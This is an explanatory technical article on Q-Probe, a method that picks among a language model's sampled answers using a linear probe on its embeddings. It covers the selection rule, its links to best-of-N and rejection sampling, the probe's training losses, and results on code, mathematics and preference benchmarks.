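# Q-Probe: choosing among a language model's answers with a linear probe

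## How Q-Probe selects an answer, and how this relates to best-of-N and rejection sampling

Q-Probe is a method for getting better answers from a language model without changing the model. For each prompt, it draws several answers, scores each one, and returns one that scores well. The scores come from a linear probe, a very small model that computes a weighted sum of the numbers that represent a text inside a neural network. Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) at Harvard University introduced the method in *Q-Probe*, a February 2024 preprint published the same year at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

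The base model is the language model that generates the answers, and its weights stay fixed. Each answer is called a completion. A reward is a number that measures how good a completion is. For a programming task, it can be 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. An embedding, or hidden state, is the vector that a model computes from a prompt and completion together. The goal is to raise the average reward of the completions the user receives.

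Older ways to improve a model's answers include fine-tuning, few-shot prompting and best-of-N. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, so it requires access to them and a training run. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question. It requires only the ability to send a prompt, but the examples take up space in the context window, and the results can depend on their wording and order. Best-of-N draws N completions and returns the one that a scorer ranks highest. The scorer is usually a reward model, a second language model trained to predict reward from text, which has to process every candidate. Q-Probe keeps the sampling step of best-of-N but reduces the scorer to a single vector of weights. It can also be combined with fine-tuning or few-shot prompting, since a fine-tuned or few-shot-prompted model can serve as the base model.

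### Why selection could work at all

Q-Probe assumes that a model's embeddings carry information about which of its answers are good, even when the model often writes bad ones. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI work on the gap between generating and judging as support. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models both to answer questions and to judge whether an answer contains a flaw. They then had each model choose the better of two of its answers, and compared the quality of the chosen answers with the average quality of a single answer. The chosen answers were better on summarisation and on synthetic tasks such as adding six-digit numbers, except where a model could not do the task at all.

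Li and colleagues describe this as pre-trained models usually being better at discriminating than at generating, which is somewhat stronger than the measurement supports. The models had received supervised training in judging, and their judgement only had to be better than chance for the gap to be positive. Saunders and colleagues also note as a limitation that evaluation is not always easier than generation. The finding makes Q-Probe plausible, but whether a linear function of the embeddings can pick out the good answers has to be tested on each task.

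### What the method needs, and the selection rule

Q-Probe needs samples from the base model and an embedding of each prompt with its completion. It doesn't need the model's weights or token probabilities, which is why Li and colleagues present it as usable on top of a commercial API. But an API that sells completions may not expose hidden states, and when they tried the method on GPT-3.5, they had to take the embeddings from a different, open model run on the same text. Rewards are used only on the training prompts. At test time, Q-Probe selects an answer using only the probe's scores, without running the program or asking a person.

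For a prompt x, selection takes three steps:

1. Draw k completions a₁, …, a_k independently from the base model.
2. Compute the embedding φ(x, aᵢ) of each and its score Q(x, aᵢ) = θ·φ(x, aᵢ), where θ is the vector of learned weights.
3. Return completion aᵢ with probability exp(Q(x, aᵢ)/β) / Σⱼ exp(Q(x, aⱼ)/β).

The Q comes from reinforcement learning, where it stands for the expected return of an action in a given state. In Q-Probe, the prompt is the state and the completion is the action. The selection rule can use any real-valued function as Q, even one that doesn't estimate reward accurately, and different training objectives produce quite different functions.

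The temperature β sets how strongly the rule favours the top score. Suppose k = 3 and the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. At β = 0.1 the exponents are 9, 8 and 5, so the exponentials are about 8,103, 2,981 and 148. Dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the middle column.

| Score | β → 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

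The rule becomes best-of-N with N = k as β goes to 0, and a uniform pick among the k completions as β goes to infinity. A uniform pick is equivalent to drawing a single completion from the base model. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the selection probabilities. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β that suits one probe may not suit another whose scores are on a different scale.

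Li and colleagues used β = 0.1 for code and mathematics and β = 0 for human preferences, so their preference results come from plain best-of-48 with a scorer that uses unusually little compute.

### The limit of many completions

Why sample by this formula, when one could just take the top score? The justification is a limit theorem. Write p₀(a|x) for the probability that the base model gives completion a to prompt x. As k grows, the probability that Q-Probe returns a tends to

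p₀(a|x) · exp(Q(x, a)/β) / E[exp(Q(x, b)/β)],

where the expectation is over completions b from the base model. In words, the method takes the base model's distribution, multiplies each completion's probability by an exponential weight, and rescales so that everything sums to 1.

The proof starts with a fixed batch of k draws. The chance of returning a is the fraction of draws equal to a, times exp(Q(x, a)/β), divided by the batch average of exp(Q/β). As k grows, the law of large numbers takes the fraction to p₀(a|x) and the batch average to its expectation. The whole expression is a probability, so it is at most 1, and its average over batches therefore converges to the same limit.

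This limiting distribution is also the solution of an optimisation problem. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution π has moved from another, p₀: it is the average, over completions drawn from π, of log(π/p₀), and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Among all distributions π, the limit is the one that maximises

(expected Q under π) − β · KL(π‖p₀).

To see this, let π* be the limiting distribution and Z its normalising constant, E[exp(Q/β)]. Substituting these definitions turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of fine-tuning chat models on preferences, uses the same kind of objective with a reward model's output in place of Q. In the limit, β is therefore the amount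 of score the objective subtracts for each nat of KL divergence from the base model.

The theorem concerns maximising the probe's score, not the true reward. If the probe overrates certain completions, stronger selection returns more of them. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. They prove that as best-of-N selection gets stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. In the familiar bad case, it rises and then falls.

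A poor scorer can easily cause this fall. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) drew 8,192 completions per question from the small model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Choosing the completion that a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model scored highest lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the base model, while using a better, 7-billion-parameter reward model raised it by 13%.

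Keeping β above 0 makes selection softer, which can help when the scorer is imperfect. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found that with a weak reward model, performance dropped at large N, and softer selection reduced the drop. With a perfect scorer, the paper's analysis favours best-of-N. The experiments used full-size reward models, but the argument applies to any imperfect score, including a linear probe's.

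Hard selection can still be a sound choice. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that best-of-N with a well-tuned N is optimal for win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that an answer wins, although too large an N still risks the same problem. For pass-or-fail rewards, win rate and expected reward are equivalent, so someone selecting programs by whether they pass tests can start with β = 0 and a sensible k without losing much in theory.

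### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling, a classical method, draws from the limiting distribution exactly, without needing a large k. It requires a known number M that is at least exp(Q(x, a)/β) for every completion a. The method draws one completion from the base model, accepts it with probability exp(Q(x, a)/β)/M, and otherwise discards it and draws again until one is accepted.

Li and colleagues give the expected number of draws as M, but that holds only when the average of exp(Q/β) is 1. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, derive the acceptance rate for the same target, which implies that the expected number of draws is M divided by that average. For example, if a probe scores every completion either 0 or 1 and β = 0.1, then M = e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The sampler needs about 3.4 draws on average if 29% of the base model's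 completions score 1, and about 957 if only 0.1% do. Huang and colleagues point out that in the worst case the number of draws does grow like e^(R/β), where R is the range of the scores.

Q-Probe approximates this rejection sampler by drawing a fixed number of completions, k, instead of sampling until one is accepted. This is mostly a practical gain, because the amount of compute is known in advance, all k completions can be generated in parallel, and nobody has to find a valid bound M for a probe whose outputs have no obvious maximum. However, the output follows the limiting distribution only approximately. A fixed k also doesn't adapt to the prompt. With k = 48, Q-Probe draws 48 completions even when 3 or 4 would be enough, and stops at 48 even when the exact sampler would draw hundreds.

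Liu and colleagues observe that papers on learning from human feedback generally use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-N, or keeping the top few of N completions, rather than the statistical algorithm. They recover that practice from the algorithm by letting β go to 0. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term for a training method that generates completions, filters them with a reward model, and fine-tunes on the best. Anyone comparing Q-Probe with a "rejection sampling" baseline should check which procedure the baseline used.

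### How good is the approximation at 48 completions?

Nobody samples infinitely many completions, and the limit theorem gives no rate. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) supplies one. It covers the same selection rule, with n for k and λ for β. The KL divergence from the limiting distribution to the actual output is at most

log(1 + CV²/k),

where CV is the coefficient of variation of exp(Q/β): its standard deviation over the base model's completions, divided by its mean. The bound is small when many completions share the weight, and large when a few rare ones hold nearly all of it.

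The table shows how much this matters for the two prompts from the rejection-sampling example, assuming k = 48, β = 0.1 and scores of 0 or 1.

| | 29% of completions score 1 | 0.1% of completions score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| CV² | 2.4 | 914 |
| Bound on the gap | 0.05 nats | 3.0 nats |
| Gap by direct calculation | under 0.000001 nats | 2.75 nats |
| Chance of returning a 1, in the limit | 99.99% | 95.7% |
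| Chance of returning a 1, with k = 48 | 99.99% | 4.7% |

On the easy prompt, the upper bound is very loose and the limit theorem describes the output almost perfectly. The theorem is no guide on the hard prompt. It predicts a high-scoring completion about 96 times in 100, but the method returns one about 5 times in 100, because it can only choose from the batch and 95% of batches of 48 contain no high-scoring completion. Such a batch can't reveal the problem, since when all 48 scores are 0, the estimated CV is also 0 and the approximation looks perfect.

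The 29% figure is the base model's average success rate over the 500 problems in Li and colleagues' main coding test. Such an average can mix easy prompts with nearly hopeless ones, so it would be wrong to read 0.05 nats as the gap for the whole benchmark.

So k and β have to be chosen together. When good completions are rare and β is small, CV² is roughly one over their frequency, and k must be well above that number for the limit to be a useful approximation. For the hard prompt, getting the bound down to 0.1 nats at β = 0.1 takes around 8,700 completions. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the gap is guaranteed to be at most ε nats for every prompt whenever β is at least 1/log(1 + 4kε). With k = 48 and ε = 0.1, β must be at least about 0.33. Keeping β at 0.1 under the same guarantee would take about 55,000 completions.

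Raising β closes the gap, but only because it leaves the limiting distribution close to the base model. At β = 1, the bound for the hard prompt falls below 0.0001 nats, but even the limiting distribution returns a high-scoring completion only 0.27% of the time. A user who cares about reward should first estimate how often the base model produces a good completion, choose k based on that, and then use β to hedge against errors in the probe.

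Choosing the best of several answers can also work less well when the answers are long. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* includes a simplified case in which an answer has m independent parts and its reward is the average of the parts' rewards. Long answers then all score close to the mean, and the number of samples needed for a given improvement grows exponentially with m. With 100 parts, each scored between 0 and 1, the best of 48 answers has at most about a 2% chance of beating the mean by 0.2. Real text is not made of independent parts, but the calculation suggests why picking among whole answers may achieve little when quality depends on many parts of a long document.

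The distance from the base model is a different quantity from the gap to the limit, though both are measured in nats. For best-of-N, the usual formula for this distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 2.9 nats at n = 48. Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. With 0-or-1 scores, the actual distance can be much lower. If 29% of completions score 1 and ties break at random, best-of-48 moves only about log(1/0.29), or 1.2 nats, from the base model. A real-valued probe rarely gives different completions the same score, so the formula should be close for long texts that seldom repeat.

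For β above 0, Aminian and colleagues bound the same distance by log(k / (1 + (k − 1)·exp(−R/β))), where R is again the range of the scores. With k = 48 and R = 1, the bound is 0.96 nats at β = 1 and 3.87 nats at β = 0.1. The second value equals the bound at β = 0, log 48, to two decimal places. So for scores between 0 and 1, the β = 0.1 that Li and colleagues used for code gives essentially no better guarantee of staying near the base model than always taking the top-scoring answer.

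## Training the probe

The selection rule accepts any scores, so Q-Probe is only as good as the weights θ that produce them. Finding those weights takes five steps:

1. Collect prompts similar to those the method will be used on, along with a way to score answers to them. For their main coding experiment, Li and colleagues used the 464 training problems of MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with test cases.
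2. Sample many completions of each prompt from the base model.
3. Label each completion with its reward, for code by running the tests.
4. Run each prompt and completion through the model, and store the embedding from one layer.
5. Fit θ to the stored embeddings and rewards by gradient descent.

The last step takes a few seconds, compared with several hours for even parameter-efficient fine-tuning. That comparison leaves out the time for sampling completions and running tests, which fine-tuning on the model's own successes would also need. Storing 200 embeddings for each of the 464 prompts, at two bytes per number, takes only about 0.76 gigabytes.

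Li and colleagues released separate code for the coding and preference probes, and the published settings are similar:

| | Code | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Code-LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-7B after supervised fine-tuning |
| Training data | Completions of 464 prompts | 40,067 pairs of completions |
| Probe | Linear, 4,096 weights | Linear |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Batch size | 1,000 | 1,024 |
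| Passes through the data | 150 | 150 |

Q-Probe trains its coding probe with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. It uses the same settings for a probe trained on 7,473 GSM8K problems.

For code, Li and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95. This temperature controls how randomly the base model picks each token and is unrelated to β. Top-p restricts each pick to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Both settings help define the base distribution p₀, so a user who later samples with different settings applies the probe to a different distribution from the one it was fitted to.

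The source of the training completions may also matter. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) fitted a correctness direction to pairs of a reference solution and another model's failed attempt. For all four models tested, this direction picked out the reference solution among four options more often than chance. They then used it to rank ten programs that each model had written itself for HumanEval, another set of Python tasks. The top-ranked program beat a random pick for two models, tied with it for CodeLlama-7B and did worse for the fourth. They had fitted the direction on only 15 tasks, so lack of data may explain part of this. Still, Q-Probe's training completions for code are sampled from the base model, which avoids the mismatch between the programs used for training and those being ranked.

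### Which layer to use

Li and colleagues took embeddings from the 26th of Code-LLaMA-7B's 32 layers, reasoning that probes usually work best at an intermediate layer. A likely reason is that the last layers specialise in predicting the next token and may lose other information. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found that some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly all of 32 text-embedding tasks, such as classification and clustering.

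Studies of correctness suggest that the choice of layer matters less. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) compared the top eight of the 36 layers in a small Qwen3 model by AUC, the probability that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure (0.5 is chance). Layer 30 did best, but the cross-validated AUC varied only from 0.873 to 0.878. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) likewise found that upper layers worked best for judging mathematical solutions, and that the final layer was competitive but not always the best.

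A layer about four-fifths of the way up is therefore a reasonable default, and a user can compare a few nearby layers on held-out prompts. The held-out set shouldn't be tiny. With 15 validation tasks, Ribeiro and colleagues chose a layer for one model that was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the best one.

### Predicting the reward

The simplest training objective makes the score an estimate of the reward, using squared error:

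L_Q = E[(Q(x, a) − r(x, a))²],

where r(x, a) is the reward and the average is over training prompts x and completions a from the base model.

When rewards are 0 or 1, cross-entropy is an alternative. It treats the task as classification and uses the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to turn a score into a probability of success:

L_CE = −E[r(x, a) · log σ(Q(x, a)) + (1 − r(x, a)) · log(1 − σ(Q(x, a)))].

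The formula in Li and colleagues' paper lacks the minus sign, so minimising it as printed would lower the scores of passing completions.

The two losses put scores on different scales, which affects the choice of β. Suppose a probe estimates that one completion has a 90% chance of passing and another 50%. After training with squared error, the scores would be 0.9 and 0.5, and β = 0.1 would give odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of the better completion. Cross-entropy scores are log-odds, here 2.2 and 0, and the same β would give odds of about 3.5 billion to 1. Li and colleagues used β = 0.1 with both losses, so their cross-entropy results may come from favouring higher-scoring completions much more strongly.

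### Optimising the selection directly

The policy-gradient loss directly optimizes the expected reward of the completion that the method returns, without training the probe to predict rewards. Given k completions of the same prompt x, the selection rule picks completion aᵢ with probability ρᵢ, which is proportional to exp(Q(x, aᵢ)/β).

The loss is

L_PG = −E[r(x, a₁) · ρ₁],

averaged over prompts and over groups drawn from the base model.

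Li and colleagues derive this by importance weighting. They write the expected reward as an average over base-model samples, with each reward multiplied by π_k(a|x)/p₀(a|x), where π_k(a|x) is the probability that Q-Probe returns a. They then replace this ratio with ρ and cite their limit theorem to argue that the approximation becomes exact as k grows.

In fact, no limit is necessary. The method can return a from any of the k positions in the group, and by symmetry each position contributes equally. The first position holds a with probability p₀(a|x), and the rule then picks it with probability ρ₁, averaged over the other k − 1 draws. So

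π_k(a|x) = k · p₀(a|x) · E[ρ₁ | a₁ = a].

Multiplying by r(x, a) and summing over all completions gives the expected reward on the left and −k times the loss for that prompt on the right. The policy-gradient loss is therefore exactly the negative expected reward divided by k, for every k. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves the same identity for π_k. It also shows that ρ approximates the ratio divided by k, but this constant factor doesn't change which weights are best.

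The k in this result is the group size during training. Li and colleagues trained on batches of 100 problems with 10 completions each, but used the probe to select from 48. Their training therefore optimised selection from 10, which penalises rare mistakes less. Suppose that 2% of completions share a flaw and the probe overrates them. At least one would appear in 18% of groups of 10, but in 62% of groups of 48. Larger training groups would bring the objective closer to actual use, but would require more samples per prompt.

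Li and colleagues also subtract a baseline, the mean reward in the dataset, from each reward, which is a standard way to reduce noise in policy-gradient training. But if each completion in a group serves as a₁ in turn, the baseline has no effect on the gradient, because the probabilities ρᵢ sum to 1.

### One gradient step

For a single group, the expected reward of the selected completion is J = Σᵢ ρᵢrᵢ, and its gradient with respect to each score is

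∂J/∂Qᵢ = ρᵢ(rᵢ − J)/β.

A completion's score should rise if its reward is above the group's current expected reward and fall if it is below. Suppose β = 0.1 and a group has four completions. Only the second passes its tests, but the probe slightly prefers the first. The last two columns show the effect of moving each score by 0.01 times its gradient.

| Completion | Reward | Score | ρ | Gradient | New score | New ρ |
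|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.475 | −0.83 | 0.092 | 0.447 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.175 | +1.44 | 0.014 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.175 | −0.31 | −0.003 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.175 | −0.31 | −0.003 | 0.173 |

The chance of returning the passing program rises from 17.5% to 20.6%. Among the failures, the first completion is pushed down the most because the rule was most likely to return it.

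Real training can't move the scores independently, since all of them depend on θ. Writing φᵢ for the embedding of completion i, the gradient with respect to θ is

1.44φ₂ − 0.83φ₁ − 0.31φ₃ − 0.31φ₄.

The exact coefficients sum to zero, so anything all four embeddings share cancels out. The step depends only on how the passing program's embedding differs from those of the failing ones.

If all the completions in a group pass, or all fail, every rᵢ equals J and the gradient is zero. A zero gradient is correct for selection, because no choice within the group would change the reward, but it can waste a lot of data. When the base model solves a prompt 29% of the time, only about 3% of groups of 10 completions all pass or all fail. When it solves a prompt 1% of the time, 90% of groups do. A training set of very hard prompts may therefore have far fewer useful examples than its size suggests.

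The gradient also nearly vanishes when the probe scores failing programs far above passing ones. If a group contains one passing and one failing program, and the failing one scores higher by 1, the gradient for the passing program is only about 0.0005 at β = 0.1. Starting with small, similar scores avoids this problem early in training.

### Why prompt difficulty gets in the way

Of the three losses, the policy-gradient loss gave Li and colleagues their best MBPP results. They argue that with squared error and cross-entropy, much of the probe's capacity goes to predicting which prompts are hard. That information doesn't help with selection, because all the candidates answer the same prompt.

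The algebra supports this. For any one prompt, the average squared error splits into two parts:

(average score − average reward)² + variance of (score − reward).

The first part of the squared error measures only how well the probe predicts the prompt's difficulty. Suppose the base model solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe that gives every completion a score of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. If it gives each completion its prompt's success rate, the error drops to 0.09, but all the candidates for a prompt still have the same score, so selection is no better than random. Cross-entropy has the same weakness. Predicting difficulty does not improve the policy-gradient loss, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves ρ unchanged.

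To check what their probes had learned, Li and colleagues averaged the scores of 200 completions for each training prompt and plotted the averages against the base model's success rate. The scores from squared error and cross-entropy rose more steeply with the success rate than those from the policy-gradient loss. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't show how much the difficulty signal reduces selection accuracy. A linear probe could in principle track difficulty along one direction and the quality of individual completions along another. But with 4,096 weights and only 464 training prompts, it can also memorise each prompt's difficulty, and the weights that do so may add noise when it compares completions.

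Later work confirms that a linear probe can easily detect difficulty. Di Cicco used only the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any code, to predict whether its first attempt would pass. The AUC was 0.881 on 444 programming tasks, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), predictions from linear probes on activations from before generation had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with how hard people find a problem, and 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate.

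A probe can look accurate across problems but be useless for choosing among answers to the same problem. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, recreated a published type of probe that uses the first four tokens of a solution to predict whether it will be correct. Across all problems, its AUC was 0.849. When Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem, using 22 problems with 256 attempts each, the AUC was 0.496, no better than chance. Four tokens contain very little of a solution, so a probe on finished answers wouldn't necessarily fail too. Still, anyone training a Q-probe should measure AUC within each prompt, or the reward of the selected completions, rather than accuracy over a pooled set.

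### Learning from preference pairs

For open-ended requests there may be no test to run, only a record of which of two completions a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, takes the probability that the preferred completion a_w beats the other, a_l, to be σ(Q(x, a_w) − Q(x, a_l)). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L_QP = −E[log σ(Q(x, a_w) − Q(x, a_l))].

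The preference loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the preferred completion's score is higher by 2. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so prompt difficulty cancels here too. For a pair with one passing and one failing program, σ of the score difference is also the chance that the selection rule returns the passing one at β = 1. The main difference from the policy-gradient loss is the logarithm, which keeps the gradient large when the probe scores the worse completion far above the better one.

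The formula assumes that both completions come from the base model. In the experiment, Li and colleagues used pairs from three public preference datasets and ran them through the model to get embeddings, so the probe learned from text the base model hadn't written. They sampled from the base model only at the selection stage.

Li and Zhu apply the same pairwise loss to correctness labels. They average it over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem, and omit problems whose answers are all correct or all wrong. On GSM8K, training with this loss gave 85.9% accuracy when choosing among eight answers, compared with 83.9% with cross-entropy. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the difference was within the noise.

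Li and colleagues also derived a loss modelled on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but didn't find it useful in practice.

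## What the experiments on code, mathematics and preferences found

Li and colleagues tested Q-Probe on programming, grade-school mathematics and open-ended requests, using models from 2023. Newer models score far higher without any selection among their answers. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 later models on common benchmarks, and the best scores were 86.2% on MBPP and 97.4% on the Python part of HumanEval-X, a multilingual version of HumanEval. The 2024 Q-Probe results are therefore out of date as a measure of what models can do, but they show how much a linear probe could improve the results of a model that often failed.

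### Code

The main experiment used Code-LLaMA-7B. Li and colleagues trained each probe on programs for the 464 MBPP training problems and tested it on 500 other MBPP problems. They also tested it, without retraining, on the 164 HumanEval problems, which are about as hard but have a slightly different format. Q-Probe chose from k = 48 completions at β = 0.1. The table shows the share of problems solved. Scores for the three probe losses are averages over ten training runs.

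| Method | Programs drawn per problem | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 1 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 1 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuning on successes | 1 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Code-LLaMA prompted to judge its own programs | 48 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned reward model | 48 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Q-Probe, squared error | 48 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
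| Q-Probe, cross-entropy | 48 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Q-Probe, policy gradient | 48 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Q-Probe plus five solved examples | 48 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Ceiling (pass@48) | 48 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, without random sampling. Both fine-tuned baselines used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

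Q-Probe's headline gain is 17 percentage points on MBPP, from 0.29 to 0.46. The 0.29 is Code-LLaMA's score with a single random sample at temperature 0.8, which is 9 points below its score with greedy decoding. About half of the gain therefore only makes up for the points lost to random sampling, which Q-Probe needs to get different programs to choose from. Q-Probe scores 8 points higher than greedy decoding and 4 points higher than fine-tuning or the five-example prompt, but it generates 48 programs per problem, while each of those methods generates one.

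The 4-point lead is not very reliable. With 500 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between two independent scores would have a standard error of about 3.1 points. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because the methods were tested on the same problems, but averaging over ten training runs doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of test problems. The 8-point lead over greedy decoding is more reliable.

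The probe's contribution is clearer when every method picks from 48 programs. When Li and colleagues prompted Code-LLaMA to judge its own programs, the top-rated ones passed 31% of the time, barely better than a random pick. Those chosen by a linear function of the same model's embeddings passed 46% of the time. So the embeddings held information about correctness that this prompt did not draw out, which is the best support in these experiments for the idea behind Q-Probe.

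The fine-tuned reward model is the closest thing to ordinary best-of-N, and it scored 0.34, worse than greedy decoding. This doesn't show that probes beat reward models in general. The reward model may have overfitted, since LoRA usually adjusts far more weights than the probe's 4,096, and 464 problems is very little data for that. It also always returned its top-scoring program, while the probes used β = 0.1. A reward model trained on a large, varied set of programs would have been a stronger baseline.

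On HumanEval, the policy-gradient probe still narrowly beat the single-program methods. It led the five-example prompt by 1 point, or between one and two of the 164 problems. The squared-error probe fell slightly below greedy decoding. Some of what the probes learned on MBPP carries over, since 0.34 is well above 0.24, but a user whose tasks differ from those in the training set should expect a smaller gain.

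Putting five solved examples in the prompt and then applying Q-Probe gave the best results on both benchmarks. The combination beat the five-example prompt alone by 10 points on MBPP and 6 on HumanEval. These gains are larger than the 4-point lead that Q-Probe alone had over the five-example prompt, and they add to an easy technique that users would probably try anyway.

Even so, the probe often failed to choose a passing program when one was available. On 76% of MBPP problems, at least one of the 48 programs passed. On those problems, a random pick would succeed about 38% of the time (0.29/0.76), while the policy-gradient probe succeeded about 61% of the time and returned a failing program about 39% of the time.

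### How the code results changed with more data and more samples

Li and colleagues also trained probes on random subsets of the MBPP problems. A probe trained on 50 problems with the policy-gradient loss scored 0.40, above greedy decoding and close to fine-tuning on all 464. With 200 completions per problem, though, that still meant running and scoring 10,000 programs. The approach therefore suits code, where running tests takes little compute, better than tasks where a person has to grade every answer.

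The differences between the losses became clearer as k increased. The policy-gradient probe kept improving, though its curve was flattening by k = 48. The squared-error and cross-entropy probes got slightly worse, a decline that strong selection on an imperfect score can cause. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy-gradient loss being closer to the selection rule.

A larger k is not necessarily better, so someone using squared error or cross-entropy should try several values on held-out problems. This takes little extra work, because the smaller batches can be drawn from the same 48 scored programs per problem.

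Changing the base model can matter more than any of these choices. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared models of similar size on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with stricter tests. With one program per problem, the instruction-tuned Code-LLaMA-7B solved 46.0% of the problems and the newer Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 71.2%. That 25-point difference is larger than any gain from Q-Probe on MBPP.

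### GPT-3.5 through an API

For the test on GPT-3.5, Li and colleagues took the embeddings from Code-LLaMA-70B. They also tried a text-embedding model that OpenAI sells separately.

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Code-LLaMA-70B embeddings, squared error | 0.68 | 0.57 |
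| Code-LLaMA-70B embeddings, cross-entropy | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Code-LLaMA-70B embeddings, policy gradient | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI text embeddings, policy gradient | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| OpenAI text embeddings, policy gradient, three-layer probe | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Ceiling (pass@48) | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The best gain on MBPP with GPT-3.5 was 4 points, much smaller than with Code-LLaMA-7B. Li and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-3.5 was already good at these tasks and because the embeddings came from a different model. The first reason seems to explain most of the difference, since perfect selection could have added only 15 points, compared with 47 for Code-LLaMA-7B. If the probe had captured the same share of the available gain as it did with Code-LLaMA-7B, it would have added about 5.4 points instead of 4.

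On HumanEval, the policy-gradient probe scored 0.58, just below the 0.59 that GPT-3.5 gets from a single greedily decoded program. The cross-entropy probe did best, at 0.64. This reverses the ranking from the Code-LLaMA-7B experiment, although the 6-point gap is only about ten of the 164 problems. The policy-gradient loss is a sensible first choice, but it is still worth comparing with other losses on the task at hand.

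OpenAI's text embeddings were nearly useless to a linear probe. Li and colleagues think this is because such embeddings are built for search and probably come from a smaller model. Replacing the linear probe with a three-layer network raised the MBPP score to 0.68 but lowered the HumanEval score to 0.51, which is worse than picking an answer at random. When the three-layer network was trained with cross-entropy, its HumanEval score fell to 0.47. The larger network seems to have learned features of MBPP programs that lead to worse choices on other problems.

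A 70-billion-parameter model had to read all 48 programs for every problem to produce the better embeddings. Scoring the programs therefore took about as much computation as a reward model of that size would need, even though training the probe takes little.

### Mathematics

On GSM8K, a single random sample solved 25% of problems and greedy decoding solved 29%. Q-Probe solved 45%, and pass@48 was 80%. The 16-point gain over greedy decoding is twice the gain on MBPP. One possible reason is that GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, about 16 times as many as MBPP, but the base model and the type of task matter too.

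Li and colleagues did not report results for majority voting, an obvious baseline on GSM8K. Because the answers are numbers, one can sample 48 solutions and return the most common number, with no probe and no training. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the gain required a trained scorer. Newer models also leave much less room for improvement. Li and Zhu describe GSM8K as close to saturated when selecting from eight answers by Qwen3 models.

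### Human preferences

The preference experiment used the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and three datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, OpenAssistant, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The probe was trained on 40,067 pairs, 20% of the 200,336 available. For each test prompt, Q-Probe returned the top-scoring of 48 answers (β = 0), and GPT-4 judged whether it was better than the answer people had preferred in the dataset. A 50% win rate therefore means parity with those reference answers, many of which were written by people.

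Li and colleagues compared Q-Probe with three ways of fine-tuning the same model:

- Offline PPO adapts a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to a fixed dataset, giving preferred answers a reward of +1 and rejected ones −1.
- DPO raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one.
- KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, and uses a loss modelled on how people weigh gains and losses.

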